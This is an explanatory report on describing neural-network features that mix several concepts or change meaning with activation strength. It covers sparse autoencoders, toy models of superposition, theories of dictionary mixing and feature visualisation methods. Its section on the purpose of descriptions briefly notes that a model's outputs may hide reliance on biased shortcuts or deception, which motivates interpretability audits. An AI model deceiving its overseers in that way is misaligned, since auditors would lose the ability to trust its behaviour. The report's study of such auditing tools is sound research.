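# Describing neural features that combine several concepts or change meaning with activation strength

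## What a feature is and why one description can fail

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots. A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input, which might be zero for one photograph and large for another. A neuron activates, or fires, when its activation is above zero. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute new activations for each token, so a neuron can fire on one word of a sentence and not on the next. Much of interpretability involves finding which inputs make a neuron fire and describing them in words.

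Researchers also describe units that they extract from a network after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern is a dictionary feature, and its activation is the amount of that pattern in the sum. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with a news classifier that represents each token by 768 numbers, and their SAE rewrites those numbers using eight of its 6,144 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained much larger SAEs, with up to 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of those features were active on a token.

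In this report, "feature" on its own means any unit, such as a neuron or a dictionary feature, whose activation is a single number and which someone tries to describe. Researchers often use the word more loosely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, apply it to any geometric structure in a network's activations that tracks a concept and is causally relevant to it. In this report, a concept is a property of the input that a person can recognise and name, such as "a dog" or "the colour red".

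*Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This definition assumes that each feature represents a single concept and that only the concept's presence or absence matters, so a weak activation means the same as a strong one. Either assumption can be false, and a short description fails differently in each case.

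### What a description is for

A description states in ordinary language what makes a feature activate. For example, "mentions of two Nintendo games systems" is a serviceable description of one dictionary feature in the news classifier. Someone who has read a description should be able to predict whether the feature will activate on a new passage. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats a description as a rule for separating text that activates the feature from text that does not.

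Describing features also helps people check what a model represents. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) noted that a model's outputs alone might not reveal whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. Modern networks have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one, so the OpenAI team had GPT-4 write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8 out of 1. The team acknowledged that some neurons might represent many distinct concepts, in which case no short description would be adequate. More recently, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed dictionary features among the practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour in its alignment assessment.

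Such uses make a partial description more harmful. If an auditor trusts the label "deception" on a feature that also fires, more weakly, on stage magic, the auditor will see deception in harmless text. If the label is narrower than the feature, the auditor will instead overlook cases that the feature does detect. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, endorse a stricter standard than prediction: a feature should activate reliably on the concept, and changing the feature should change the corresponding concept in the model's output. They also repeat a recommendation from earlier work at Anthropic to treat machine-written descriptions as hypotheses.

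### Several concepts in one feature

The best-known feature without a single concept is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020, *Zoom In*). To check whether the neuron was responding to something these share, such as the slight resemblance between headlights and eyes, the researchers generated images that excite it. The images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all three.

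Researchers call a feature that combines several concepts polysemantic, and one with a single concept monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic features is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activation space.

No short phrase fits the InceptionV1 neuron. "Cats" leaves out the cars, and a phrase broad enough to cover everything, such as "familiar objects", would also cover thousands of images that don't activate the neuron. A list of meanings is accurate enough, but lists make the connections between neurons harder to understand. As Olah and colleagues point out, a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each becomes 25 connections to think about.

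The problem occurs in language models as well as vision models. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models and reports that methods that write a description in a single pass struggle with them. When Templeton and colleagues looked through random samples of 50 neurons and 50 dictionary features from Claude 3 Sonnet, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts, and the dictionary features were much easier to interpret. This difference is the main argument for using dictionary features, but a feature can be easier to interpret than a neuron and still combine several concepts.

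### Meaning that changes with strength

Barez and colleagues formally define a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation, and if interventions on those activations affect the model's behaviour for both concepts. Because both activations must be large, the definition excludes a feature that fires strongly for one concept and weakly for another, yet a single description can fail just as badly for such a feature.

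The news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues, which sorts articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology, has a dictionary feature whose meaning broadens at lower activations. Of the six snippets that activate it most, with activations up to about 3, five mention nuclear or atomic weapons. Kerrigan and colleagues also examined six snippets with activations between 1.58 and 2.02. Their subjects include troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan, an attack reported by Israeli media and plans for autonomous states, but none mentions a nuclear weapon. Kerrigan and colleagues summarise this lower band as international conflict more broadly. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would describe the feature as "nuclear weapons", which fits none of the snippets in the lower band.

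A second feature from the same classifier is less tidy. Its strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle. Weaker activations, between 1.94 and 2.82 on a scale that runs to about 8, include the private craft SpaceShipOne, the Huygens probe and a probe passing Venus, but also the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space and a mention of the USS Enterprise. The paper takes this last one to be the aircraft carrier, which shares its name with one of the shuttles. But the snippet, "like something from the uss enterprise", comes from a science and technology article and could just as easily mean the starship from *Star Trek*, which would belong with the spacecraft. Researchers who tried the paper's tool also complained that the snippets showed too little of the article to judge what a feature represents. With six snippets per band, the two features show that meaning can vary with activation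 strength but give little evidence of how often it does.

The two features also show that "the meaning changes with strength" covers more than one situation. At least three need separating.

A feature's strong examples can be a specific case of what its weak examples have in common. For example, a feature might respond weakly to stories about international conflict and strongly to stories about nuclear weapons, most of which also involve international conflict. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. It is debatable whether the meaning changes in such cases. The feature may represent one broad concept, with activation strength reflecting how close an example is to the concept's centre. A description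 based only on the strongest examples would then be too narrow, but a single description can still work if it mentions strength, such as "landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge".

In still milder cases, weaker activation means a weaker match to the same concept, so the description doesn't need to change. For example, the curve-detecting neurons that Olah and colleagues studied respond moderately to imperfect curves and to curves at slightly the wrong angle.

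A feature's meaning can shift to an unrelated concept when it activates weakly. The weak examples then share something that the strong ones lack, or are connected with them only by an accident of spelling. "Shuttled" looks like an example. Such a feature needs a second description for the lower activation range, because a single description broad enough to cover both concepts would be useless. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers, in their 2023 work on dictionary features, warned that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, still lists features that represent different concepts at different strengths as a topic for future research.

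**Noise.** The weak examples have nothing in common with the strong ones or with each other, so there is nothing to describe. Templeton and colleagues expect this of very weak activations. They observe that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make a feature more specific at the low end without much damage to the SAE's reconstruction of the original activations. They are also less concerned about unclear weak activations because, they say, the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does. That seems a fair point about behaviour, but it does not help someone using the description to predict when the feature fires.

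In practice, it is hard to tell whether a feature's weaker activations reflect a broader version of the same concept, a second unrelated concept, or noise. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 activating examples for each of four features matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all matched well, and the match loosened as strength fell. A middling rating suggests a related, more general concept. A rating of 0, however, could come from either a second unrelated concept or noise, and only comparing the poor matches with each other could separate the two. Some cases are also borderline. Their feature for transit infrastructure (trains, tunnels, ferries) fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts, and readers might disagree about whether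 this reflects a general idea of passing through something or is a stray activation.

The paper suggests several causes for the loosening, including that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, that the SAE may separate concepts imperfectly, and that overlapping directions may interfere with one another. The four features were also chosen because they have simple interpretations, so the result probably overstates how well simple descriptions fit dictionary features in general.

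### Choosing the examples

To describe a feature, a person or an explainer (a language model that writes descriptions) works from an example set rather than from everything the network has processed. An example set is a small collection of inputs and the feature's activations on them. There are three basic ways to choose the inputs.

The most common method is to take the top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which the feature is strongest. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how much such choices affect the results, still follows this standard practice and gives the explainer the ten highest-activating sentences. The pipeline in *FADE* (2025) draws from the 1,000 strongest samples for each feature, partly to avoid outliers, but even these are only the top 0.001% of its dataset.

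The alternative is to sample from each activation range, so that weak and middling activations appear beside strong ones. The examples this produces depend heavily on how the ranges are defined. Quantiles put equal numbers of activations in each range, while equal-width bands divide the activation scale into equal intervals. Suppose a feature has a maximum of 8 and fires on 1,000 inputs, 900 of them below 2. If the ranges are quartiles, the lower three lie entirely below 2, and so does most of the highest one. With four equal-width bands, three lie above 2, but they share only 100 inputs, and the top band may hold very few. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses equal-width bands, building its test sets from five examples in each of four bands between zero and the feature's maximum. When a band has too few examples, it makes up the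 number with further top-activating ones.

Finally, one can draw inputs at random, regardless of activation. Most of the dictionary features that Paulo and colleagues studied were active on less than 0.1% of the data, so almost none of the inputs in a random draw activate the feature. Such a draw reveals little about what the feature responds to and is mainly useful for catching a description that is too broad. When Paulo and colleagues compare "random" sampling with other methods for writing descriptions, however, they mean a random choice among the inputs that do activate the feature.

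An explainer would presumably describe the nuclear-weapons feature as "nuclear weapons" if given its top examples, and as something about international conflict if given examples from several activation ranges. Both descriptions would fit the examples they were based on.

Paulo and colleagues tested real pairs of such descriptions. For one feature, the top examples produced a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole distribution added cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy. The researchers gave each description to a second language model and asked it which passages would activate the feature, a test on which guessing gets about half right. The model was right 74% of the time with the buffer description and 93% with the wider one. For a feature about food, the description from the top examples did better. It clearly described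 meals and leftovers, and the model was right 89% of the time. The wider sample produced a vague description about prepositions, articles and words of quantity, which scored 54%, hardly better than guessing. Wider samples did better on average across more than 500 features, but the food feature shows that weak examples can hide a pattern that is obvious in the strong ones.

Testing a description involves the same choice. If the test inputs also come from the top activations, a description that fits only those will pass, and Paulo and colleagues note that such a test would not have revealed their own finding. Some recent work combines top examples with examples from across the activation range. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer receives up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. The test uses separate articles,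 with up to 50 activating examples spread over the quartiles, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble those that activate the feature but do not activate it. In this paper, the hard negatives come from places where a similar dictionary feature fires instead.

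## Why one unit responds to several concepts

Superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic features, starts from the fact that a language model has to represent far more concepts than a layer has directions at right angles to one another. A layer with 768 neurons has only 768 such directions. To study how training deals with this shortage, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to analyze. They generated the data themselves, so they knew every concept in it, which nobody does for a real model.

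### Five concepts in two dimensions

Each input to Elhage and colleagues' first network is a list of numbers, x, with one number per concept, which they call a "feature". A concept's number is 0 when the concept is absent and a random value between 0 and 1 when it is present. The sparsity is the probability that a concept is absent. The network compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and is trained to rebuild x from h as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

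The matrix W gives every concept a direction, and h is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. To rebuild a concept, the network computes how far h extends along that concept's direction and adds a constant, b, called the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance.

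When a network has only two dimensions for five concepts, the number it represents depends on sparsity, or how often each concept is absent. If the concepts are always present, the network represents only the two most important, in directions at right angles. If each is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network never represents more than two.

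The extra concepts cause interference, which is a false reading for a concept that is absent. If the concept directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when only one concept is fully present, the reading for each neighbour is cos 72°, or about 0.31. The readings for the two more distant concepts are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. A bias of −0.31 would remove the positive false readings too, but it would also reduce the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

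Interference does more damage when two concepts occur together. The directions of two non-neighbouring concepts add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along the direction of the concept between them. The network then cannot distinguish the two concepts from a weaker instance of the third. At 90% sparsity, though, a given pair occurs together in only 1% of inputs, so this confusion does less harm than dropping three concepts would. Superposition therefore appears as concepts become rarer.

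*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the available dimensions as a limited resource divided among concepts. In the notation of a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a concept's share of a dimension is ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², where wᵢ is the concept's direction and the sum runs over all concepts, including itself. The share is 1 for a concept whose direction is at right angles to all the others. In the pentagon, each of the five concepts has a share of 0.4, so together they use up both dimensions. In the 2022 paper's toy model, the best allocation gives each of the most important concepts its own dimension, makes less important ones share, and leaves out the least important.

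### From overlapping directions to mixed neurons

Overlapping directions do not by themselves explain why a particular neuron is polysemantic. In the first toy network, rotating all the directions together would not change the output, so which concepts affect which neuron is arbitrary. A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation can make neurons polysemantic even when no directions overlap. For example, two concepts that lie along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer each affect both neurons.

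Individual neurons matter more when a ReLU acts on each one separately, because rotating the directions that represent concepts then changes the result. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network, with 40 neurons, to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. When each input was nonzero 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single concept. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. In between, the network had both kinds, and neurons for the most important concepts tended to handle only one.

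### Mixing by accident

A network can also develop polysemantic neurons when it has more neurons than it needs. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a second origin of polysemanticity that can operate alongside superposition. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, shows the mechanism most clearly. It uses a network similar to the first one of Elhage and colleagues, with an added penalty on the total size of the activations in the compressed layer.

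The penalty pushes all of a concept's weights towards zero at the same rate, while the pressure to reconstruct the concept strengthens each weight in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the concept. That neuron is usually the one whose random starting weight for the concept was largest. With m neurons, the probability that two concepts have their largest starting weights on the same neuron is 1/m. If those two weights have the same sign, the concepts interfere and the larger weight pushes the smaller one to zero. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so there is no error and the neuron continues to represent both concepts.

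With n concepts there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons in a layer of m neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 concepts, that is about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and about four in a layer of 4,096. Training runs across this range agreed well with the formula. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per concept.

The result probably depends on the training data, in which each input contained exactly one concept. If two concepts that share a neuron occurred together, their opposite contributions would cancel and the network would lose both, so training would favor separating them. Because the signs are opposite, the neuron's most positive activations show only one of its two concepts. A researcher who looked only at top-activating examples would miss the other, which is at the negative end of the scale.

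*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives separate evidence that initialization affects how monosemantic a network becomes. Networks that began training with negative biases ended up about as monosemantic as the best ones trained with an activation penalty, and had lower error. So a polysemantic neuron does not necessarily mean that the network lacked the capacity to represent concepts separately.

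Some units that seem to mix concepts may need neither explanation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a seemingly polysemantic neuron can share a word. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may just be responding to the word "bank".

### What the weights imply about activation strength

Many neurons in the absolute-value network had a large weight for one primary concept and smaller weights for others. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from the primary concept, while its weaker ones would be much more mixed. They noted that earlier work had found this pattern in language models.

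For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(1.0 A + 0.4 B − 0.2), where A and B are the strengths of two unrelated concepts, each between 0 and 1. At full strength, A alone gives 0.8 and B alone gives 0.2. An activation of 0.8 therefore guarantees that A is present, but an activation of 0.2 could come from B at full strength or A at a strength of 0.4.

How often each concept occurs matters as much as the weights. Suppose A occurs in 1,000 of every million tokens and B in 50,000, independently and always at full strength.

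| Concepts present | Activation | Tokens per million |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2 | 50 |
| A alone | 0.8 | 950 |
| B alone | 0.2 | 49,950 |

The 1,000 strongest examples all contain A, but 98% of the tokens on which the neuron fires contain only B. A description that mentions only A therefore fits every top example but doesn't cover that 98%. Varying the strengths of A and B makes little difference. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A is strong enough to activate the neuron in 800 of its 1,000 appearances and B in half of its 50,000, so B still causes about 97% of firings.

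The same neuron looks different under the two ways of dividing up activations. If examples were drawn by quartile, almost all of them would show B. If they were drawn from four equal-width bands, the lowest band would show B, the second would be empty, the third would show A, and the highest would show A and B together.

The bias determines whether the neuron fires for B alone. If the bias were −0.4 instead of −0.2, B alone would give 0, and the neuron would fire only when A was present. Rounding weak activations to zero can make a feature more specific for the same reason.

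The example depends on unequal weights. With equal weights, both concepts would appear among the top examples, as cats and cars do for the InceptionV1 neuron. Elhage and colleagues found one reason a network might learn unequal weights. In an arrangement they call asymmetric superposition, a neuron might take in one concept with weight 2 and another with weight −½, then pass them on with weights ½ and 2, so that each comes out at the right size. The second concept hardly interferes with the first, but the first interferes strongly with the second, and another neuron suppresses the resulting false output.

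The weights could also explain the different kinds of weak activation. If B is a broader concept related to A, the feature's meaning seems to widen as activation falls, but if B is unrelated, the meaning changes. If a neuron had small weights for fifty rare concepts, its weak activations would look like noise even though each had a definite cause.

### When the best dictionary mixes concepts

A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, which should reduce the need for concepts to share features. But its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features and does not require each feature to represent one concept. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that the best dictionary by this objective can be polysemantic.

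They describe a dictionary by three numbers. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error. The polysemanticity score is the average, over all features, of 1 − cos² of the angle between a feature's direction and that of the closest true concept. A feature aligned with one concept contributes 0, and a feature halfway between two concepts at right angles contributes 0.5.

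Their most general theorem is that requiring purer features can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion, because the requirement only removes options. The theorem doesn't establish whether the requirement ever makes either one worse. They show that it can by analysing a case with three concepts and a dictionary of only two features.

Suppose the concepts are horse, saddle and boat. Of every 100 pictures, 10 show a saddled horse, 4 a horse alone, 1 a saddle alone, 12 a boat alone, and 73 none of these. The best pure dictionary has one feature for horses and one for boats. It misses the saddle in 11 pictures, and its features activate 26 times. A mixed dictionary, with one feature for horse and saddle together and one for boats, makes 5 errors, on the 4 horses without saddles and the saddle without a horse. If the joint feature activates only when both concepts are present, the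 two features activate 22 times, so the mixed dictionary has both lower distortion and a lower rate.

The paper states the general condition as an inequality between probabilities. When the best pure dictionary leaves out saddle, the inequality means that merging saddle with horse reduces the error if saddles appear in more than half of the pictures that contain horses. Here they appear in 10 of those 14 pictures.

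Mencattini and colleagues stress that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Even three independent concepts would favour a merged feature if each were present more than half the time. This is a fair correction to earlier accounts based on correlation, but few real concepts are so common. Among rare concepts, a pair that occurs together often enough to favour merging will nearly always be correlated as well.

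The analysis treats concepts as either present or absent, so it doesn't predict activation strength. But if the horse-and-saddle feature adds up equal evidence for both concepts, with no threshold, a horse alone would activate it half as strongly as a saddled horse. The top examples would then all show saddled horses, and horses or saddles alone would appear lower down.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure of polysemanticity, which doesn't account for how easy a feature is to describe. A feature that combines horses with saddles gets the same score as one that combines horses with tax law, although "saddled horse" describes the horse-and-saddle feature well.

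The exact results depend on strong assumptions: each concept is either fully present or absent, the concept directions are known and at right angles to one another, each dictionary feature is a plain sum of concept directions, and there are no biases. In the worked cases, mixing concepts helps because the dictionary has fewer features than there are concepts. The trade-off seems to hold when the assumptions are relaxed somewhat, since it also appeared in simulations with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be at right angles.

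The theorems hold under those assumptions, but they might not apply to real activations. Researchers could test this by training dictionaries on text in which they control how often two known concepts occur together. If mixing did not increase with that frequency, the explanation would be wrong, or at least too weak to matter.

Mencattini and colleagues could not measure polysemanticity directly in a language model because the true concepts are unknown. Instead, they checked whether scores from nine existing measures of dictionary quality, applied to public SAEs for Google's Gemma, followed the trade-off. None clearly did, and they conclude that the measures are unreliable. Other explanations fit the result just as well. The theory may not hold for Gemma, or the trained dictionaries may fall too far short of the best possible ones, since the theorem covers only those.

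### Whether larger dictionaries separate the mixture

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about dictionaries. They assume that a model represents every text as a sum of a few directions, at most K, from a large fixed set of "atoms". Each atom stands for one concept, and one can recover the strengths of the active atoms from the sum.

If the atoms also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the set is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every representation exactly must use at least 2K features for some inputs. Similarly, suppose a language has a single word for "tree beside a pavement" but no word for "tree". The combined word saves effort when both are present, but describing a tree alone takes that word plus a way to cancel the pavement.

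Real dictionaries are smaller than the full set and only approximate the activations. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle", which states that a dictionary with m features recovers any atom that is common enough relative to the total frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more atoms without losing the earlier ones. The theorem assumes that the number of active features is suitably limited and that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. The proof checker Lean has verified the theoretical results, so the dispute is over whether the assumptions describe real models.

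The paper sketches, but does not prove, an extension that covers mixed features. If two atoms are strongly correlated and the dictionary has little room, it can be efficient to combine them in one feature, which Peng and colleagues call a molecule. Their example is a general "pet" atom with "dog" and "cat" atoms beneath it. A dictionary with one feature for these three atoms learns a blend that fires for all pets. With two features, it learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, and has no separate feature for pets in general. With three, it can give each atom its own feature.

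They found a similar sequence in SAEs trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a text into a list of numbers. In the dictionary with 512 features, one feature fired for at least 88% of inputs with each of the prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the closest match for "a" fired for every "ah" input but at most 39% of inputs with each of the other prefixes, which had their own features. With 131,072, a general "a" feature reappeared and fired for at least 93% of inputs with each prefix. Allowing more active features in the smaller dictionaries removed the dip, so too tight a limit on the number of active features caused at least part of it.

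A dictionary of about 4,000 features also contained a more obviously mixed feature, which responded to data transformations, electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the *Transformers* franchise. The largest dictionary had largely separate features for these. The mixed feature's direction also included a component for change in general, but many inputs that activated the largest dictionary's "change" feature did not activate the mixed one. As with the bias in the A and B example, a concept can contribute to a feature's direction without being enough to activate the feature.

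The theory's broader predictions held up well on Gemini Embedding 2 and a second embedding model. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. It would have counted against the theory if few directions had persisted, or if common parent concepts had still been missing from the largest dictionaries.

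These tests are better evidence that dictionary features are stable than that each one represents a single concept. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and an even blend of two concepts whose directions are at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them. A mixed feature could therefore match a pure one. The paper repeats the comparison at other thresholds, which helps, but a mixture could also persist unchanged from one dictionary to the next. In the transformer example, the supposed atoms are features of the largest dictionary, and Peng and colleagues say only that they seem comparatively monosemantic. Mixed features that survived in larger and larger dictionaries, with suitable limits on activity, would be more direct evidence against the theory.

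The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that removing mixtures without increasing rate or distortion requires changing the training data, while Peng and colleagues recommend larger dictionaries. The horse-and-saddle example has room for only two features, and the concept left out is almost as common as the two that the best pure dictionary keeps, so the recovery principle need not apply. With a third feature, each concept could have its own and there would be no errors, though the dictionary would use more active features. On either account, mixing should persist most among concepts that are rare or seldom occur apart.

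Both theories also assume that there is a correct list of concepts, each with its own direction. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a concept as a set of examples. Under this definition, the inputs that activate a feature form a concept even if people have no word for it, and the feature is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. A feature that fires for tigers and cars is no easier to describe this way, but the definition implies that researchers with different lists of concepts could disagree about whether the feature is mixed while agreeing on every input that activates it.

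## Images made to excite a feature

One way to find out what a feature responds to is to have a computer create an image that activates it as strongly as possible. This method, called feature visualisation or activation maximisation, dates from 2009 and became a standard way to study image-recognition networks. Researchers used it to discover the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1.

### Following the gradient

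Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from an image of random noise. The computer calculates the gradient, which is how a tiny change in each pixel's colour would affect the feature's activation. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation and repeats both steps, in their case 2,560 times. In most image networks, a feature has a copy at every position in the image, and these copies form a channel. Researchers usually maximise the average activation over the whole channel.

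Without further constraints, the result is a mass of fine, noisy patterns that excite the feature strongly but look like nothing in particular. Regularisation pushes the image towards something more natural by having the computer search for the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the activation and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. One common penalty, on differences between neighbouring pixels, suppresses noise but also discourages real edges. A second technique shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

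Adding a model trained on real pictures produces the most realistic images, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the added model. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed penalties can introduce their own biases, and that recent methods that search for a text prompt for an image generator lose information when they reduce an image to a prompt.

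### What a maximum leaves out

The neuron from the A and B example computes ReLU(1.0 A + 0.4 B − 0.2). If an image has room for both concepts, the neuron's maximum activation is 1.2, with A and B both at full strength, and the visualisation is a blend. If regularisation limits the sum of the two strengths to at most 1, the maximum is 0.8, and the visualisation shows A alone. Neither image shows B alone, although B alone caused 98% of the neuron's firings in that example.

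Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the same two outcomes for real networks. A visualisation may show only one of a channel's concepts, or show several together, which is harder to interpret. In their example, a channel in ResNet-50, another image-recognition network, responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its visualisation contains pieces of both.

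Repeating the process from different noise rarely helps, because in early experiments different random starts usually led to the same final image. Aiming for a moderate activation instead of the maximum is not enough either, because A or B can produce the same weak activation, and the optimisation has no information about which of them causes it in real images.

### Getting several images from one feature

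In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) start the optimisation from averages of real images instead of from noise. For a neuron inside the network, they collect the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate it most and cluster them by the network's own activations. They then average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and use each average as a starting point.

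For the output neuron that detects grocery stores, this produced separate images of rows of fruit, a cashier and a shopfront. These are different views of one concept, so several distinct images do not prove that a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron in the sixth layer was harder to classify. Its visualisation looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested describing it as "something underwater". They could not determine whether the neuron responded to one abstract concept or several specific ones, and two other techniques did not resolve this.

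An optimisation that starts from a real concept can still drift away from it. Images of stuffed peppers turned into whole peppers. For one inner neuron, a photocopier and a truck both turned into what looked like a yellow dog. The same could easily happen to a weakly represented concept. For the A and B neuron, the top 2% of inputs would mostly contain B alone, so some starting points would show B, but adding A would still be the fastest way to raise the activation. The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters by hand, and the method returns that many images regardless of how many concepts there are.

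The 2017 article takes a simpler approach that needs no real images. It generates a batch of images together and adds a diversity term, which penalises images for resembling one another. To measure resemblance, it calculates how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places within an image, then compares the results between images. The penalty can reveal concepts that a single image misses, but it can also force meaningless differences, such as the unrelated eyes it sometimes added. For a neuron that responds to balls, the images showed several kinds of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

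The diversity term gave the first clear picture of the cat-and-car neuron, unit 55 in layer mixed4e. The batch of images showed cats, foxes and cars. The article concluded that single neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. When Olah and colleagues returned to the neuron in 2020, they listed cat legs but not foxes. Even for a much-studied neuron, the list of concepts depends on which images people look at and how they name what they see.

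A third approach is to specify each concept by name. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) generates an image that activates both a neuron and one of the network's output classes, such as "suspension bridge". It also uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to keep the image close to a text prompt for that class. Roughly, it maximises the CLIP similarity multiplied by (neuron activation + γ × class score), where γ, between 0 and 1, controls the influence of the class.

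Ju and colleagues applied this method to a neuron in ResNet-18, using the 25 classes most closely connected to it. They identified three concepts in the images: long diagonal lines in bridges and fountains, round holes in saltshakers and manhole covers, and animal faces. However, they published examples from only 12 of the 25 classes, and they picked those examples to match concepts in the real images that activate the neuron most. The examples therefore show that the method can illustrate concepts already visible in photographs, which is easier than discovering them.

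In a survey, eight specialists chose these images as the easiest to understand 80% of the time, compared with 4% for ordinary visualisations. Among 20 non-specialists, the figures were 43% and 17%. The survey did not test whether the images helped people predict the neuron's activation. Some of what appears in an image can also come from the prompt rather than the neuron. Ju and colleagues warn that the class name "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump" may put Donald Trump's face beside the instrument.

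### Separating the concepts first

Hesse and colleagues split a mixed channel in two before visualising it. For a channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, they compare which channels in the preceding layer contribute to it for each kind of image. If the two sets differ enough, they make two copies of the channel and remove from each the connections that mainly serve the other concept. A third new channel corrects for whatever the copies still share, so the network's output stays the same.

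Across the mixed channels found in the same layer, the new channels reached 114% and 125% of the original activation on their own concept. Their average activation on the other concept was slightly negative. The new visualisations of the clock and cauliflower were also cleaner, though the clock image still had faint cauliflower patterns. The method detects mixing by comparing labelled classes, so it would miss two concepts that occur within the same class. So far, it handles only two concepts at a time.

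Other recent work applies visualisation to dictionary features, which tend to be less mixed than neurons. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features in image generators and finds that the usual regularisers behave differently depending on whether an SAE has first separated the activations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) visualises features in a network that processes images of patients' neurons. Both still maximise a feature's activation, so they have the same problems as neuron visualisation if the feature combines concepts or changes meaning at lower activations.

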